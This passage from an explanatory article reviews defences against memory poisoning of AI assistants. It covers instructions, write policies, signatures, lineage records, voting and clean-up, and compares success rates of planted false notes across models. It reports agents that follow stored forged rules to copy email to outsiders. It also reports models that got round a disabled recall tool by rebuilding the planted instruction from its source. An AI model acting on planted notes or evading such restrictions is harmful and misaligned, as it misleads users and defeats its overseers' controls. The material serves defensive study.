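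A detector that ran only when the assistant was about to save a note would raise fewer false alarms. If the assistant saved a note from one page in a hundred and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, a million pages would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. Each false alarm would stop a note from being saved, but the user would still have access to the page.

### Instructions not to save outside material

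Pulipaka and colleagues tried adding instructions to the model's prompt not to form memories from outside material. They compared a plain instruction, an instruction optimised automatically against attacks, spotlighting with a strict reminder, and the plain instruction combined with spotlighting. They tested each defence against the refined template from their main experiment and against an adaptive version of it, which they produced by running the same search on the defended prompt.

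The table shows write rates for false preferences. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second for the adaptive one.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Spotlighting | Plain instruction and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8%, 93.2% | 0.0%, 2.6% | 69.6%, 84.0% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6%, 90.4% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 4.6%, 4.8% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
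| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0%, 6.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6%, 98.8% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4%, 96.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

Against the original attack, the optimised instruction brought most models close to zero. The adaptive attack then raised Kimi K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro from 0.4% to 25.2%. (The paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek, but both of its tables give 25.2%.)

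The best defence depended on the model. Spotlighting kept the attack success rate below 5% on Kimi K2.6 but did little to protect DeepSeek V4-Pro. The plain instruction stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost none on the GPT models. Developers would need to test defences on the model they use, and probably again after each update.

The zeros may also understate how often a better attack would get through, because the adaptive attack was not particularly strong. In many cells it did worse than the original, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the plain instruction.

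These instructions would probably not stop a promotional link, since they still let models save whatever the user asks them to save.

Rules that apply only after a note is in memory may be even less effective. Leong tested agents that had already stored the forged rule about copying email to an outside auditor. The system prompt forbade them to send email to any address the user hadn't supplied in the current session and required them to check where recalled facts came from. Seven of the nine models still followed the stored rule, so the attack succeeded 77.8% of the time.

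### Deciding what to save

Dash and colleagues recommend a narrow write policy, which specifies what the agent may store, as the simplest first defence. They support this by comparing OpenClaw with Hermes, but those agents differ in many other ways.

Pulipaka and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by giving the same 420 conversations to five language models acting as memory managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's note in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The more cautious managers often saved nothing in borderline cases, but the comparison didn't measure how many genuine user preferences they would also have failed to save.

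A developer can also limit what the manager reads. In these tests the manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so the planted claim could reach the manager only through the answer. This may be why most models had lower write rates with a separate manager than when they wrote their own notes.

Under a stricter policy, the assistant would ask the user before saving anything from an outside source. The request should show the exact note and its source. The user should confirm with a button instead of a reply in the chat, because Rehberger's attack on Gemini turned an ordinary "yes" into permission to save. Nobody has tested such requests on real users, who might approve them out of habit.

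Faizan proposes that the assistant score each note for risk and ask the user only about suspicious ones. A phrase such as "from now on" adds 30 points, an unfamiliar company or contact adds 30, a contradiction with an existing note adds 40, and a sensitive subject such as payments adds 20. The score also depends on the note's source. If the memory already lists the company's travel portal as the official provider, the assistant holds any note that names another provider until the user decides.

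This is a proposal with a short demonstration program, and Faizan reports no trial. The program's rules are crude and simpler than the proposal's. It adds 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed a note and another 25 if the note contains a word such as "booking" or "support". The agent won't use a note that reaches 50 points, so it would reject a legitimate note about a hotel booking if the user hadn't confirmed it.

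Under the full proposal, the invented recall of the Alder's rivals would score few points beyond those for an unknown source, because it contains no command, no new contact and probably nothing that contradicts an earlier note. The contradiction check also favours the earlier entry, so if the planted note is already in memory, the check delays the user's true preference.

### Recording where a note came from

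Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that filters that look only at a note's content can't guarantee security, because an attacker can always write a false statement that reads like a true one. The formal proof is loose, since a filter that rejected every note would be secure but useless. The practical point is still sound, because false company policies written in ordinary business language got past a filter that looked for suspicious keywords and unusual text in every case tested.

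Sharma's first remedy is to have the server sign each note it writes with a cryptographic code and ignore any note without a valid one. In tests on 15 questions about an invented company's policies, false entries inserted directly into the database misled the undefended agent in 93–100% of cases, but never misled the agent that used signatures.

When the attacker instead used the agent's normal channels, the agent signed the false entries itself, and they succeeded as often as before. An assistant would likewise sign a note that a web page got it to save. Changing the signing key invalidates older notes, so it also works as a crude form of expiry. Sharma suggests doing this every 30–90 days, but the user would also lose genuine notes. None of these studies tests whether expiry reduces poisoning.

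Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, add a record of each note's ancestry. It works like this:

1. When the agent writes a note, the system records which earlier notes and documents influenced it, and how strongly.
2. If a strong enough chain leads back to an outside source, the system marks the note as untrusted, even if the agent has since rewritten it.
3. The assistant may still use an untrusted note to answer questions.
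4. A separate program blocks sensitive actions, such as sending email or money, that depend on the note.

The mark survives only if the influence at every step is above a chosen threshold. In one example, the influence is 0.9 at the first summary and is multiplied by 0.7 at each later one, so at step k it is 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹. With a threshold of 0.3, the mark survives three summaries (0.44) but not five (0.22). A lower threshold would preserve the mark for longer, but would probably also mark more harmless notes.

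Most of the evidence comes from a scripted test with three fixed attacks and no live model. MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped one. The test confirms that the program follows its rules, but it doesn't measure how often the program would stop attacks in real use.

Ouyang and Hou also ran a small trial in which live models summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex attempted the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, no attack succeeded, but with so few runs the true rates could still be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini.

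MemLineage fails if the agent writes a note without recording which page it came from, because the default setting then trusts the note. A strict setting blocks sensitive actions that depend on notes with no recorded source. In a check of four harmless workflows, it blocked the one in which the user had directly saved an instruction to send an email.

Blocking whole actions can also stop legitimate tasks that mix trusted and untrusted material. In 13 scripted cases of this kind, blocking every sensitive action left all of the users' tasks incomplete. Checking each value separately allowed nine to be completed, for instance by replacing a planted account number with the one on a trusted bill, and let none of the attackers' values through.

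MemLineage wouldn't stop the Alder recommendation, because answering a question isn't a sensitive action. Its record of where the memory came from could still help if the product showed it to the user, since "prefers the Alder, saved from a kettle website in March" is easier to question than "prefers the Alder". MemLineage treats the user's prompts as trusted, so it wouldn't catch a prompt pre-filled by a promotional link unless the product labelled it.

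### Outvoting a planted note, or not reading it

In Sharma's second remedy, the system retrieves 20 notes, draws five at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A second model then classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the majority verdict decides which answer the user gets. The system doesn't need to identify the planted note.

A single planted note has a 5/20 = 0.25 chance of being in any one draw. To win the vote, it has to be in at least three of the five draws, and the probability of that is

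10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

The attack should therefore succeed at most 10.4% of the time, and it succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. In a more realistic test, where the attacker planted the entry by sending ordinary queries to the agent, the success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The protection weakens quickly with more planted notes. The upper limit rises to 40% with two and 68% with three. When the store held only ten genuine notes, three planted ones succeeded in 92.7% of trials. This weakness is serious because planted notes often multiply as an agent acts on them, as Yang and colleagues found with MemoryDojo.

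By the same arithmetic, a true fact that the user stored only once would also lose most votes. Sharma reports that correct answers to ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, so those questions probably didn't depend on single notes, but answers from a personal assistant's memory often do. The judge also has to recognise a malicious answer, and a deployed judge wouldn't have the known right and false answers that came with each test question. The method also needs ten model calls per question instead of one.

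Sharma compared this with a version of A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence that produces one answer with memory and one without, and discards the memory if the answers differ. Attacks succeeded against that version in 3.8% of 450 trials. Sharma calls the two defences comparable, but A-MemGuard probably did better, since the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. But it offers no guarantee, and it might discard many genuine personal notes, because a note about the user's taste is supposed to change the answer.

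Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models that always stored the attacker's rule. The bluntest defence was to remove the tool that lets the agent read its notes. Filters on the user's message never received the planted text, because it came from a retrieved document. Small detectors on retrieved documents received it but didn't flag it, although three frontier models flagged it in a separate test.

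Removing the recall tool cut the attack success rate to zero for eight of the nine models, but it gives up most of the benefit of memory. In a further test, three other models bypassed the restriction in 32.5–97.5% of runs by finding the attacker's document again and reconstructing the instruction from it.

### Cleaning up after a planted note

If a user asks for wedding-present ideas in April and wonders why the assistant keeps suggesting the Alder, Microsoft advises asking it to explain the recommendation and provide references. The reply may mention a saved preference, but the model could also give a plausible reason unrelated to it.

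The user should therefore check the stored memories directly. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is in the Copilot chat settings, under "Personalization", then "Saved memories". The user finds "prefers the Alder kettle", doesn't remember saying so, and deletes the entry.

The assistant may have used that note for a month by then and made new notes from it. One might record that the user accepted a suggestion of the Alder for a new kitchen, and a summary of a shopping session might list it as the user's choice. The user needs to search for the product, its maker and the kettle site, then read through everything saved since March, because a search for "Alder" wouldn't find a note that only says its rivals had been recalled.

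The assistant may also still have access to the original text. Leong's results show that a model can recover an instruction from its source after losing access to the stored copy. If the user kept the kettle page in a folder that the assistant can search, they should delete the page too, or the assistant may save the same claim again.

Asking for kettle advice in a new conversation is a useful check. If the Alder comes up again without a good reason, a copy probably remains. Its absence is less conclusive, because a differently worded question might retrieve a different note.

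An ancestry record like MemLineage's could make clean-up much quicker, because an administrator could find every note that descended from the kettle page. Sharma's signed log and Faizan's proposed memory history could also help trace when a note appeared. None of the three sources tests a clean-up, so the number of copies such a search would miss has not been measured. Without these records, the surest method is to clear the whole memory, which also deletes the true notes about the user's budget and taste.
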